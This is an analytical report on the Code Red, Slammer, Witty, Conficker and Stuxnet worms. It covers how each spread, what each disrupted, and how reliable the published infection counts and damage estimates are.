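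The first version of Code Red spread slowly because every copy tried the same addresses. Each copy ran 100 searches in parallel, and the author had given each search's random-number generator a fixed starting value. This mistake let Moore and colleagues reconstruct the lists of addresses from the code. The first three machines they saw spreading the worm, in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Atlanta and Foshan (China), were not on any list, so the author had probably infected them directly. The researchers found no evidence for or against the involvement of Chinese hackers.

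The corrected version used a different seed on each machine. It appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. By midnight the researchers had seen more than 359,000 infected addresses probing the unused parts of the Internet they monitored. New infections peaked at more than 2,000 a minute at around 16:30. At that moment, a filter meant to relieve congestion from the worm on a campus router cut off the researchers' main recording. They filled the gap for the rest of the day with sampled records from the same router and data from two smaller networks. The daily total is therefore fairly reliable, but the duration of the peak is unknown.

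### What Code Red disrupted

Code Red was due to start flooding the White House website with traffic at 8 p.m. Washington time on 19 July. The worm's author had written the site's numerical address into the code instead of its name, so the target could not change. GCN's *White House sidesteps Code Red worm* (2001) reports that the site moved to the next address up, 198.137.240.92, and that visitors who typed the name still reached it. Ryan wrote on the security mailing list Bugtraq that evening that the site's apparent Internet provider had also blocked the old address where its network met others. A worm that looked up the name before attacking would have followed the site to its new address.

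The worm's search for computers to infect caused more trouble than the planned attack. Some routers, modems and printers with built-in web pages crashed or restarted when they received the worm's request, although it could not infect them. *Information Security* (Rhodes 2001), testimony to Congress by GAO's chief technologist, lists other reported effects of Code Red and its successor. The Defense Department briefly shut down its public websites, a Treasury agency disconnected itself from the Internet, customers of the telephone company Qwest lost high-speed service, and FedEx delivered some packages late. Rhodes took these cases from media and expert reports and does not say how long most of them lasted.

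Few of the infected machines seem to have hosted busy commercial websites. Using network names, Moore and colleagues identified 21 percent of the machines still infected in early August as home or small-business connections and only 0.5 percent as web servers, though more than half had no name. Many owners probably did not know that their computers ran a web server.

Internet companies played down the outbreak. A spokesman for AOL Time Warner told IT World Canada that the worm had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 1.2 million residential customers of its Road Runner cable service. Yet Moore and colleagues had counted 5,862 infected Road Runner addresses on 19 July alone. Business customers might account for some of the difference, but more likely the company did not know how many of its customers had the worm.

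### How quickly people patched

Code Red existed only in memory, so restarting a computer removed it. But the worm could reinfect an unpatched computer, and on 19 July it reinfected some while their owners were installing the patch.

From 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues tested a random 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day. Patching increased by only about 1.5 percent a day in the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. The patched share rose substantially, from 32 to 64 percent, only after the worm returned. By 14 August, owners had patched about 66 percent of the infected machines in Britain and 60 percent in the United States, but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China.

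American officials were more positive about the warning campaign. In a statement included in the US State Department's *Malicious Software Still Threatens, but Crisis Averted* (2001), the FBI's infrastructure protection centre said that people had applied more than a million patches in a week and that this had significantly blunted the second outbreak.

The evidence on how much the patching helped is mixed. An analyst at CERT estimated that the August outbreak had infected about 150,000 systems. That fits with what Staniford and colleagues inferred from the worm's slower growth, that fewer than 40 percent of the original servers were still vulnerable. But Moore and colleagues saw 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, only 23 percent fewer than in July, and their survey suggests that about two-thirds of the original victims had not patched by then. The survey is more direct evidence than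 the growth rate, because some Internet providers were blocking web traffic, which would have slowed the worm even if nobody had patched.

Code Red II, which began using the same flaw on 4 August, installed a back door that let any knowledgeable attacker run programs on the infected machine. Neither restarting nor patching the machine removed the back door, so Rhodes advised owners to reformat the hard disk and reinstall all their software. The worm was programmed to stop on 1 October. Code Red II made the cleanup after Code Red far more expensive, and loss estimates usually combine the two worms.

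### Where the $2.6 billion came from

Moore and colleagues put the cost of Code Red and its successors at more than $2.6 billion, a number many later accounts repeat. They took it from the research firm Computer Economics rather than measuring the cost themselves. The firm's estimates for several email worms are also doubtful.

Computer Economics' first widely reported total for Code Red was $2.05 billion, published while Code Red II was still spreading. According to IT World Canada, the firm took a "consensus" of 760,000 infected computers from news reports and expert analyses, and estimated clean-up costs at $300 to more than $1,000 per server. Rhodes reports that by the end of August the firm had raised its figures to 975,000 servers and $2.4 billion. The firm's *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002) gives the final figure of $2.62 billion.

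The number of infected machines is probably overstated. Moore and colleagues counted 359,000 addresses on the worst day, but they never found more than 143,000 active at once in August. Code Red II attacked the same servers, so it probably added few new victims.

The breakdown of the costs also changed. The $2.05 billion total included $1.29 billion for cleaning up infected systems and $716 million for lost productivity. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the $2.6 billion total included $1.5 billion for lost productivity, more than double the earlier figure, but only $1.1 billion for clean-up, even though clean-up now included inspecting more than 8 million servers. Clean-up costs cannot have fallen while the number of infected machines was rising, so the firm that made the estimates must have changed its assumptions.

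A rough check gives a total below the $2.6 billion estimate. Cleaning 359,000 machines at $300 to $1,000 each would cost between $110 million and $360 million. If an administrator spent an hour inspecting each of 8 million servers, at perhaps $50 an hour, that would add $400 million. Together these costs come to between $510 million and $760 million. The rest of the estimate depends on lost productivity, which few companies had measured, so $2.6 billion is best treated as an upper limit.

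### Why Slammer was faster

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, and a smaller version of it that came with other products. The British researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw it exploited, and Microsoft released a patch in July 2002, six months before the outbreak. Even Microsoft had not installed the patch on many of its own servers, according to CBS News' *Internet Worm's Potential Is Scary*. Moore and colleagues found that the worm's author, still unidentified months later, had borrowed much of the code from a published exploit.

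Slammer could send probes much faster than Code Red. Code Red was about 4,000 bytes long and had to open a connection to each target before sending its code, so its parallel searches spent most of their time waiting for replies, often from addresses with no computer. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, the basic unit of Internet traffic. The database software it attacked accepted such packets without a connection, so the worm could send one to an address and immediately move on to the next.

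A machine infected with Slammer could therefore send probes as fast as its Internet connection allowed. Moore and colleagues estimate that each machine sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second early on, and the fastest machine they observed sent 26,000. Estimates for Code Red range from 6 to 11 a second per machine.

The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. This is a minimum, because errors in Slammer's random-number generator kept many copies from ever probing the monitored networks. An industry group quoted in *Internet Worm Hits Airline, Banks* (Krebs, 2003) put the number at 160,000 or more. The worm's growth rate suggests a figure in between. Each infected machine initially found about seven victims a minute. At 4,000 random probes a second across 4.3 billion possible addresses, that rate requires about 125,000 vulnerable machines.

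### How long the outbreaks should have taken

Code Red's published doubling time is 37 minutes, and Slammer's is 8.5 seconds. At those rates, Code Red would take about 11 hours to spread from one machine to 359,000, which is between 18 and 19 doublings. Slammer would take about 2.3 minutes to spread from one machine to 75,000, which is about 16 doublings.

Both doubling times, however, seem to contain the same error. Moore and colleagues equate seven new victims per minute with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which is one minute divided by seven. This is the average time one machine needs to find its next victim. The infected population doubles sooner because each victim immediately starts infecting others. The correct doubling time is 0.69/K, where K is the initial infection rate per machine. The 37 minutes given for Code Red likewise matches one hour divided by 1.6, the value of K the researchers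 fitted to their data.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| K | 1.6 per hour | 7 per minute |
| Doublings needed from one machine | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Total time at that rate | 11.4 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| Doubling time from 0.69/K | 26 minutes | 5.9 seconds |
| Total time at that rate | 8 hours | 1.6 minutes |

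Code Red's peak fits a doubling time of 26 minutes better than one of 37. In the simple growth model, new infections peak when the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines. The peak rate is N·K/4, where N is the number of vulnerable machines and K is the initial growth rate. A 26-minute doubling time means a K of 1.6 per hour, which gives about 2,400 new infections a minute, in line with the observed peak of more than 2,000. A 37-minute doubling time would give fewer than 1,700. It would also put the peak more than eleven hours after the release, but the actual peak came after about six and a half. Even a 26-minute doubling time puts the peak at eight hours if the worm started on a single machine, so its author may have released it on about ten.

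The whole outbreak took about 14 hours, because growth slowed as uninfected machines became scarce. People were also disconnecting and repairing machines, and the worm stopped spreading at midnight.

A shortage of uninfected machines would have slowed Slammer only a little. In the simple model without congestion, the worm infects 90 percent of vulnerable machines in about two minutes, but it actually took up to ten. If 75,000 machines had each sent 4,000 probes a second, they would have sent 300 million a second in total. The actual rate levelled off at about 55 million a second after three minutes because the networks could carry no more.

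At 55 million probes a second, Slammer sent as many probes every 78 seconds as there are Internet addresses. Random guesses often repeat, so covering 90 percent of addresses would take about three minutes if every probe arrived. But an Internet monitoring firm told Krebs that an average of 20 percent of packets were lost at the height of the outbreak, and losses on the most congested links were probably much higher.

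### What Slammer disrupted

Slammer broke out at about 12:30 a.m. New York time on a Saturday. Most of the disruption happened inside organisations that had infected machines. A single infected server could send more traffic than its site's Internet connection could carry, which cut off every other computer there. The traffic also crashed routers and switches by exhausting their memory or processors.

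Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines could not serve customers for part of Saturday. A spokeswoman quoted in ATM Marketplace's *BofA ATMs impacted by computer worm* (2003) said many of them, perhaps most, were working again by mid-afternoon. In Vancouver, many cash machines and shop payment terminals failed for a couple of hours, according to eWeek.

Continental Airlines delayed and cancelled flights after Slammer overwhelmed its ticketing systems and check-in kiosks. Krebs reports that the systems and kiosks were working again by Saturday afternoon, but the airline's website was down for most of Sunday, and callers to its reservations line waited more than 140 minutes. South Korea lost almost all its Internet service. The longest outage that CBS News describes was at the mortgage lender Countrywide, which was still repairing its systems on Monday and expected to finish early on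 Tuesday.

The failure that came closest to threatening lives was at a centre outside Seattle that handled emergency calls for two police departments and at least 14 fire departments. Dispatchers had to work with paper and pencil for hours, but they could still take calls and send help. CBS News knew of no deaths from the outbreak.

Slammer also reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The company's firewall blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used, but a consultant's direct line into the company network bypassed it. According to a notice from the US nuclear regulator, NRC (2003), the worm entered through this line and overloaded the plant's network. A display that shows operators the reactor's most important safety readings was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The plant's computer engineers had not known a patch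 existed.

There was no danger of a nuclear accident. The plant had been shut down since February 2002, after workers found a hole in the reactor head. The worm did not affect the plant's control and protection systems, and the safety display had an analog backup (SecurityFocus, 2003). The backup and the separate control systems would also have helped at a running plant, but losing the two computers would have made its operators' job harder.

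Slammer's victims recovered quickly because the worm existed only in memory. Many owners shut down the infected machine, disconnected it, installed the patch and restarted it, with few if any ill effects.

Computer Economics estimated that Slammer's damage would exceed $750 million, according to Avasant's *Slammer Worm* (2003), or more than $10,000 for each of 75,000 infected machines. Such a high figure per machine is not absurd, because much of the cost fell on customers and on organisations whose networks were congested. But the estimate appeared within a week of the outbreak, without a calculation, and some of the interrupted business was postponed rather than lost.

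### Witty's small vulnerable population

Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that worms as fast as Slammer put less common software at risk. A worm that picks addresses at random takes longer to find vulnerable machines when there are few of them, so a group of fewer than 20,000 had seemed fairly safe. The researchers estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour.

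The Witty worm confirmed this a year later. It attacked firewalls and other security products from Internet Security Systems one day after the flaw became public, and infected most of the roughly 12,000 vulnerable computers within 45 minutes. The victims had taken the precaution of installing security software, but most had almost no time to patch it.

Restarting a machine could not restore the data Witty had overwritten. But the small number of computers running the vulnerable software limited the total damage. Even if Witty had ruined all 12,000 machines at a cost of $10,000 each, the direct loss would have been $120 million.

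Slammer could have done similar damage to at least six times as many machines. Nicholas Weaver, who helped analyse it, said in the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Shatters Previous Speed Records for Spreading through the Internet* (2003) that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of the machines it infected.

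## Why did Conficker's millions of infected machines cause so little harm?

Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008 onwards, and its creators could send new programs to many of them. Apart from new versions of the worm, the only programs they are known to have installed were ones that sent spam and sold fake antivirus software, in April 2009. Defenders cut most of the infected machines off from the creators, but at least 200,000 stayed within their reach, and there is no record of the creators doing anything destructive with them.

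Conficker installed itself on each machine, hid and waited for commands, so its authors could add a destructive payload after release, while Slammer's author would have had to write one beforehand. Infected machines that receive commands from one controller form a botnet, which criminals can use themselves or rent out.

### How it spread and took orders

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008, outside its monthly schedule, because attackers were already using it. The first version of the worm, Conficker A, appeared four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that on the first night, the number of infected computers probing one monitoring site for victims rose within 15 hours from about 3,000 an hour, mostly carrying older worms, to 115,000 an hour. On average, the number doubled at least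 every three hours, which is much slower than Code Red.

In January 2009 the security company Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch. Many people with counterfeit copies of Windows could not install it or were afraid to try. Version B, released on 29 December, disabled many antivirus products. It could also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer protected a network.

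Every day, each infected computer used the date to calculate a list of 250 web domains and tried to contact them. Conficker's creators could calculate the same list, register one of the domains and leave instructions there. Defenders had learned to block botnets that relied on a few fixed addresses, but Conficker's addresses changed daily. The worm also rejected any program without its creators' digital signature, so rival criminals could not take over the botnet, and defenders who owned a domain could not use it to make the worm delete itself.

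Researchers soon worked out how the lists were made, which let them register the names first. The security company FireEye had tried this in late 2008 against another botnet, Srizbi, but ran out of money after about two weeks, and Srizbi's authors regained control. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that by late January 2009 the company Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker names a day at its own expense. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, then agreed to waive its fees. Microsoft, domain registries, security companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every name for the next ten days.

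The worm's creators responded with version C, which began reaching machines in early March. From 1 April it generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 national and general top-level domains, and each machine tried 500 of them. This made blocking far harder, but it also made each name less useful to the creators, since only about one machine in a hundred would try it on a given day. Version C also let infected machines pass files directly to one another over a peer-to-peer network, so they could get orders without using domains.

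The Working Group had less than three weeks to get domain operators in over 100 countries to cooperate. Most agreed, though some wanted a court order first. In March the group missed two or three of version B's domain names (the Rendon Group gives both numbers), which helped Conficker's creators upgrade nearly a million machines to version C.

### Why the infection counts differ

The Working Group counted infections by running sinkholes on the domains it had taken over. Andre DiMino, a member of the group, said in Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* that changing and shared IP addresses could make the count too high or too low.

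Other methods gave very different results. IBM found signs of the worm at 4 percent of the addresses it monitored, which could mean tens of millions of infections worldwide, according to Computerwoche's *IBM sees Conficker hitting 4 percent of PCs*. DiMino did not believe that 4 percent of all PCs had the worm. Kaspersky Lab found only 200,652 addresses in 24 hours, but Prince (2009) explains in *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* that it had counted only the machines in the peer-to-peer network. One of Kaspersky's researchers said the total was still in the millions.

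The counts also come from different months. Internet News' *Researchers* reports a Working Group figure for July 2009 well above the one for April.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 15 million | machines, estimated by the security company F-Secure | The Rendon Group |
| April 2009 | 200,652 | addresses in the peer-to-peer network in one day | Prince |
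| April 2009 | 3.6 million | addresses with versions A, B or C | Prince |
| July 2009 | over 5.5 million | active addresses | Internet News |
| October 2009 | about 7 million | systems with versions A, B or C | Piscitello |
| Late 2009 | 5 to 13 million | machines with versions A or B, behind about 6 million addresses | The Rendon Group |

In the last row, the same 6 million addresses could represent fewer than one machine each, on average, or more than two. Five million or more machines at the peak is a reasonable estimate from these figures, but they don't support a more exact one.

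### What the authors did with it

People often say that Conficker's authors never used it. That is wrong, although they used it very little.

On the night of 8 April 2009, machines with version C began sending one another commands to download new files, Kaspersky Lab (2009) reported. The update, version E, installed two programs. SpywareProtect2009, a fake antivirus product, reported false infections and, according to Kaspersky's research site Securelist, charged $49.95 to remove them. Waledac sent spam. One infected machine sent 42,298 spam messages in 12 hours, according to Internet News' *Conficker Kido spooling up 80,000 spam emails a day* (2009), though that machine may have been unusually busy. The whole Waledac botnet, which also included computers infected by other means, could send about 1.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 1 percent of the world's spam.

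Version E deleted itself on 3 May, less than four weeks after it appeared, and left version C in place. The Rendon Group says this also uninstalled the fake antivirus program, but Microsoft's account, which Piscitello quotes, mentions only the worm's main file. Some machines may therefore have kept sending spam after that date.

The Rendon Group reported in 2010 that it knew of no update or new instructions from Conficker's creators after version E. No one is known to have used Conficker to erase or encrypt files, knock websites offline or attack infrastructure. The millions of machines that still had version A or B received no new program after the upgrades of March 2009.

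This left a great deal of capacity unused. The worm let its authors run any program they liked on the infected machines, so they could have sent out a program that wiped files the same way they sent the spam program. Kaspersky saw 200,652 addresses in one day, about 30 percent of the rough worldwide estimate for NotPetya, and more than a million addresses had version C that April. Having millions of home and office PCs does not by itself give access to the networks that control air traffic or banking. The journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote a book about Conficker, said in a radio interview reported by LAist that the botnet could take over such networks, but nobody has shown that it could.

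### What it disrupted

Most of the documented harm came from the infection itself and from efforts to remove it. The worm infected British Ministry of Defence systems in January 2009, including desktop computers on warships and submarines. In France, the navy isolated its network, and aircraft at several bases could not take off because crews could not download flight plans. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material, lists more than 800 infected computers at hospitals in Sheffield and an estimated 7,500 at 13 schools in Rochdale.

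The clearest cost figure comes from Manchester City Council, where an infection in February 2009 caused an estimated £1.5 million of disruption and left the council unable to issue traffic tickets. Almost a year later, Greater Manchester Police disconnected itself from the national police computer for three days as a precaution, so its officers had to ask other forces to run routine vehicle checks.

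### The $9.1 billion estimate

In April 2009 the Cyber Secure Institute put Conficker's cost at up to $9.1 billion. That would make it nearly as costly as NotPetya, which destroyed data at large companies. *Conficker's estimated economic cost?* (Webster, 2009) quotes the institute as saying that it extrapolated from studies of the average cost of similar attacks, and included the cost of fighting the worm and buying security software. The institute also estimated a cost of about $200 million if the worm had infected fewer than 200,000 machines.

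The two estimates seem to come from multiplying different infection counts by the same cost per machine. The $200 million estimate works out to $1,000 for each of 200,000 machines. At that rate, $9.1 billion corresponds to 9.1 million machines, close to the 9 million that Prince reports as the highest number security companies had given. The Working Group's 3.6 million addresses would give $3.6 billion.

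The lower estimate is no more reliable than the higher one. Its count of 200,000 almost certainly came from Kaspersky's study of the peer-to-peer network, so it leaves out most of the infected machines.

The bigger problem is the figure of $1,000 per machine. It is an average based on estimates for earlier worms, which were often badly inflated, so it may be too high. Conficker was also designed to use little processing power and bandwidth, and many owners never noticed it. Microsoft released a free removal tool in January 2009, yet at the end of the year millions of machines still had the worm, and nobody had spent anything on cleaning them.

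Manchester lost about $2 million at the exchange rate of the time, so it would take more than 4,000 organisations with similar losses to reach $9.1 billion. Far fewer cases have been published, though many victims surely didn't disclose their losses. If owners cleaned 2 million machines at $100 to $300 each, the cleanup would have cost $200 million to $600 million, plus the cost of disruption at places like Manchester. The number of machines and the cost per machine are both guesses, but a total in the hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps the low billions, is more plausible than $9.1 billion.

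Housman of the institute defended the estimate by arguing that the cost should include the time and effort that companies, governments and security experts had wasted on the worm (De Maesschalck, 2009, *Conficker worm estimated to have caused $9.1 billion in damages*). He was right that a botnet can be costly even if its owner never attacks anyone, but the institute did not measure those costs.

### Why the authors held back

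The best-known explanation is that Conficker became too conspicuous. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises an article by Bowden, who drew on a 2015 paper in a restricted US government journal. Bowden wrote that most experts now blame Ukrainian cybercriminals who wanted a platform for theft, and that the worm's growth drew so much attention that it became "too hot to use". Some commentators had made a similar point at the time, including eWeek's *Conficker's Big Day Passes Quietly, but Was It Really a Bust?*, which noted that the attention would make the botnet hard to sell.

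The timing only partly supports this explanation. Press coverage peaked just before 1 April, when version C was due to start contacting its new domains, and the worm's creators installed their spam program a week later. The attention therefore did not stop them from using the botnet, though it may have persuaded them to settle for a small, quick profit.

Some evidence suggests that Conficker's creators planned to make a small profit all along. According to Securelist, the first version had also tried to download fake antivirus software, in November 2008, before the worm was famous. That version also avoided machines with a Ukrainian keyboard, possibly to keep its creators out of trouble with the local police. Both details suggest that they were ordinary criminals, who would have had little to gain from wrecking the computers they hoped to make money from.

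Members of the Working Group give more credit to the defence. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 of them, and all but one considered the Working Group at least a qualified success at slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. They were judging their own work, but they also called the effort to clean infected machines a failure and said that a truly determined author would have found a gap in the blocking. Piscitello, who took part in the response for ICANN, calls the containment temporary and says the method does not scale.

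Blocking the domains probably kept Conficker's authors from commanding most of the machines infected with versions A and B. It cannot explain their restraint with version C, because the April 2009 update reached its targets through the peer-to-peer network. They could have installed something destructive on those machines but chose not to.

Other theories have less support. Some researchers suspected a government had made the worm, and others thought it was a decoy to distract defenders from more profitable botnets. Conficker's creators quickly rewrote the code in February and March, which suggests that they wanted to keep control of the machines and makes the decoy theory less likely.

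The long silence of Conficker's creators afterwards is harder to interpret. The press lost interest after April 2009 while millions of machines remained infected, so fear of publicity should have faded. But the main domains stayed blocked, and the number of IP addresses with version C fell to between 300,000 and 400,000 by December. Ukrainian police arrested three people in connection with the worm in 2011, though there is no record of their conviction. Without a confession or the creators' messages, nobody can say whether the creators were afraid, had lost access to most of the botnet or had found easier ways to make money.

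## How did Stuxnet pursue one target while limiting its own spread?

Stuxnet's makers wrote it to break uranium centrifuges at a single plant, Natanz in Iran. The worm infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but nearly all of them had nothing for its payload to attack. It spread partly through the same Windows flaw as Conficker. Stuxnet's makers limited it to local networks and USB drives, whereas Conficker searched the whole Internet for computers to infect, which helps explain why Conficker infected some fifty times as many machines.

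VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found Stuxnet in June 2010. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, and in 2012 American officials described the operation to a New York Times reporter. Most public knowledge of the code comes from two analyses, Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* and the later *To Kill a Centrifuge* by the industrial security consultant Langner (2013). Langner also examined the design of the targeted plant.

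### What had to match before the payload ran

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a fast rotor, which separates the lighter, more useful atoms from the rest. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Small industrial Siemens computers, called controllers, managed the valves and motors. Engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers using Siemens software called Step 7.

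Stuxnet looked for Windows computers that had Step 7. On other machines it copied itself, hid and sent a few details about the computer to its makers' servers. When it found Step 7, it altered a controller's code only if the attached equipment matched a particular configuration. According to Langner, one of its two payloads then waited for a combination of readings from the plant that might occur very rarely.

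That payload raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges by closing the valves that let gas out of a cascade while more gas kept flowing in. It also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the relief valves stayed shut. It played back 21 seconds of earlier sensor readings in a loop, so the operators' screens showed a normal process. Somebody uploaded a sample of this version to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time.

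The other payload, which the attackers introduced in 2009, was much simpler. About once a month it changed the speed of the rotors. One month it ran them at 84,600 revolutions per minute, a third above their normal 63,000, for fifteen minutes. The next month it took fifty minutes to slow them almost to a stop and speed them up again. A rotor vibrates at certain speeds as it speeds up or slows down, and each pass through those speeds can break it.

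Stuxnet may not have been the first self-spreading program with such a narrow purpose. In April 2026, the trade publication SecurityWeek reported on Fast16, an older sabotage program that could copy itself and tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software.

### How the makers limited the spread

The early version hardly spread, because somebody had to install it by hand or open an infected Step 7 file. The 2009 version could copy itself through USB drives and local networks. Langner suspects the attackers added this because they had lost direct access to the people who used to carry it into the plant. By 2010 Stuxnet used four zero-days, two of them for spreading.

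Symantec found several limits on Stuxnet's spread in its code. A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers. The worm's network methods worked only within a local network, and it never guessed Internet addresses as Code Red and Slammer had. It quit if the date was later than 24 June 2012 when it arrived on a machine, or if it found a certain number in the Windows settings, which may have marked computers that the makers wanted to spare.

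The attackers also chose their first targets carefully. Each copy of Stuxnet carried a log of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The ten original infections occurred between June 2009 and May 2010, and two of them seem to have hit the same computer.

The 12,000 infections nevertheless covered 1,800 network domains. Langner thinks contractors who worked at Natanz took infected laptops to their other clients, whose own contractors carried the worm further. Some of these companies linked their offices through private connections over the Internet, so a "local" network could reach another continent. Langner rejects the popular explanation that a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, because an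 infected controller held the payload but not the code for spreading.

The cap on USB drives could not prevent this, because it limited the number of infections from each drive, not the total. If every infected computer passed the worm to one drive and every drive infected three more computers, ten infections would become 30, then 90, and would pass 100,000 in the ninth round. Such a cap slows an outbreak, but stops it only if each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average.

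The stop date came too late to matter much, three years after the earliest infection Symantec traced and two years after the worm's discovery.

The figure of 100,000 is fairly reliable for a worm count. From 20 July 2010, Symantec monitored the traffic that infected machines sent to the makers' servers. The messages included each computer's name and internal address, so Symantec could tell apart machines that shared a public address. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran, behind some 40,000 public addresses in more than 155 countries. The true number was probably higher, since machines without an Internet connection could not reach the servers. New reports from Iran also stopped on 22 August, most likely because the country had blocked connections to the servers.

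Both analyses suggest that the makers accepted some of this spread. Symantec thinks they may have considered it necessary for reaching the few computers that programmed the controllers, because those computers were probably not on any network. Langner adds that reports from infected machines could have helped the makers identify contractors and perhaps secret nuclear sites.

But Langner found nothing in the code that could disable the payload once it was on a controller. Stuxnet's makers could at first send updates to infected Windows computers that were online, but they lost that ability after Iran's block in August 2010.

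### What it damaged

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* presents that number as a question, and it is uncertain because some of those centrifuges would have broken anyway. Iran's centrifuges were an old and fragile design, and officials close to the international nuclear inspectors said that up to 10 percent could fail in a normal year. With about 4,000 running, as in the summer of 2010, that would be up to 400 failures a year without sabotage. A loss of 1,000 within a year would be well above this.

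Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm infected. Langner acknowledges that the problems visible in inspectors' reports from 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme vary even more. Langner puts it at two years, as he already did in 2011, according to Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011). A Dutch newspaper investigation, summarised in Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran*, puts it at "several years", but a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the attack "relatively ineffective".

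Production figures partly support the sceptics. The Institute for Science and International Security found that Iran's enriched uranium output rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher level in the following months. Iran could replace broken centrifuges quickly and had about 5,000 spares in 2010.

Output remained far below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve, so Stuxnet may have prevented a larger increase. But it cannot explain the whole shortfall. Langner thinks Iran was running the centrifuges at reduced pressure to protect their rotors, which would have made the centrifuges inefficient even without the worm. Any estimate of the delay therefore depends on a guess about how well the plant would have worked without Stuxnet.

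Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" and argues that its makers wanted to wear out centrifuges early rather than wreck the plant, so that Iranian engineers would blame their own equipment. The code supports this. The pressure attack monitored the centrifuges closely and broke off before the gas could solidify and destroy hundreds of them at once. The speed attack left the plant's protection system running, although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it. Langner thinks they had little to gain from greater destruction, because Iran had so many spare centrifuges that it would have lost no more than the same two years.

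Outside Natanz, the main burden was removing the worm from Windows computers. Iranian officials said the worm had also infected the nuclear power station at Bushehr, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment*. A power station has no centrifuge cascades, so the payload should have stayed inactive there.

### The $2.9 billion loss

Johansmeyer's 2024 list of costly cyberattacks gives a loss of $2.9 billion for Stuxnet, but Halstead and Righetti could not find the source of this figure. They left Stuxnet out of their own analysis because they doubt that it caused even $800 million in damage, the list's minimum, and they describe its economic damage as relatively limited.

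Simple arithmetic supports them. Cleaning 100,000 computers at $300 each would cost $30 million. For the total to reach $2.9 billion, each of 1,000 centrifuges would have to account for almost $2.9 million in losses, though Iran was mass-producing them from an obsolete design. Counting the political value of the delay might bring the total closer, but the other entries on the list consist of business interruption and repairs, which are a different kind of loss.

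### What the precision cost

Estimates of what the attackers spent range from a few million dollars to $2 billion, largely because they cover different things.

The highest estimate of Stuxnet's development cost comes from SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian*, which covers the same Dutch investigation. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, reportedly told one of the newspaper's sources that it cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. The security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted this second-hand figure, and Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, found it hard to take seriously without knowing how it was calculated. A reader's comment under his post suggests one explanation, quoting Raiu as estimating $20 million for the malware and $1 billion for the whole operation.

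Stuxnet involved much more than programming. According to the Dutch investigation, an engineer working for Dutch intelligence got into Natanz and installed a water pump that carried the worm. Langner replied that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet, but the attackers clearly had detailed knowledge of the plant, which someone had to collect. Rebecca Slayton concluded that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders probably tens of millions, according to a summary of her study by ISSF, a forum for research on international security.

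The malware alone cost far less than the whole operation. Symantec thought it might have taken five to ten core developers six months, or 2.5 to 5 person-years. Computerwoche's *Why Flame can't be the world's most complex malware* quotes an estimate of "less than a few million dollars" for a team of that size. The Langner Group puts development at around $10 million. Raiu's $20 million is the highest of these estimates, though he had earlier said about $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Cost of Developing Cyber Weapons Drops from $100M Stuxnet to $10K IceFog*. None of these figures comes from the attackers' accounts, and only the rough gap between the cost of the code and the cost of the operation deserves much confidence.

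Much of the expense came from making the damage exact and making it look accidental. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested the payloads on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges react differently. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. The result was also fragile. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the pressure attack useless.

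An attacker who does not care about secrecy or who else gets hurt can avoid most of this work. Langner warns that cruder attacks on power or chemical plants would not need a state's resources, since many such plants use the same standard equipment.

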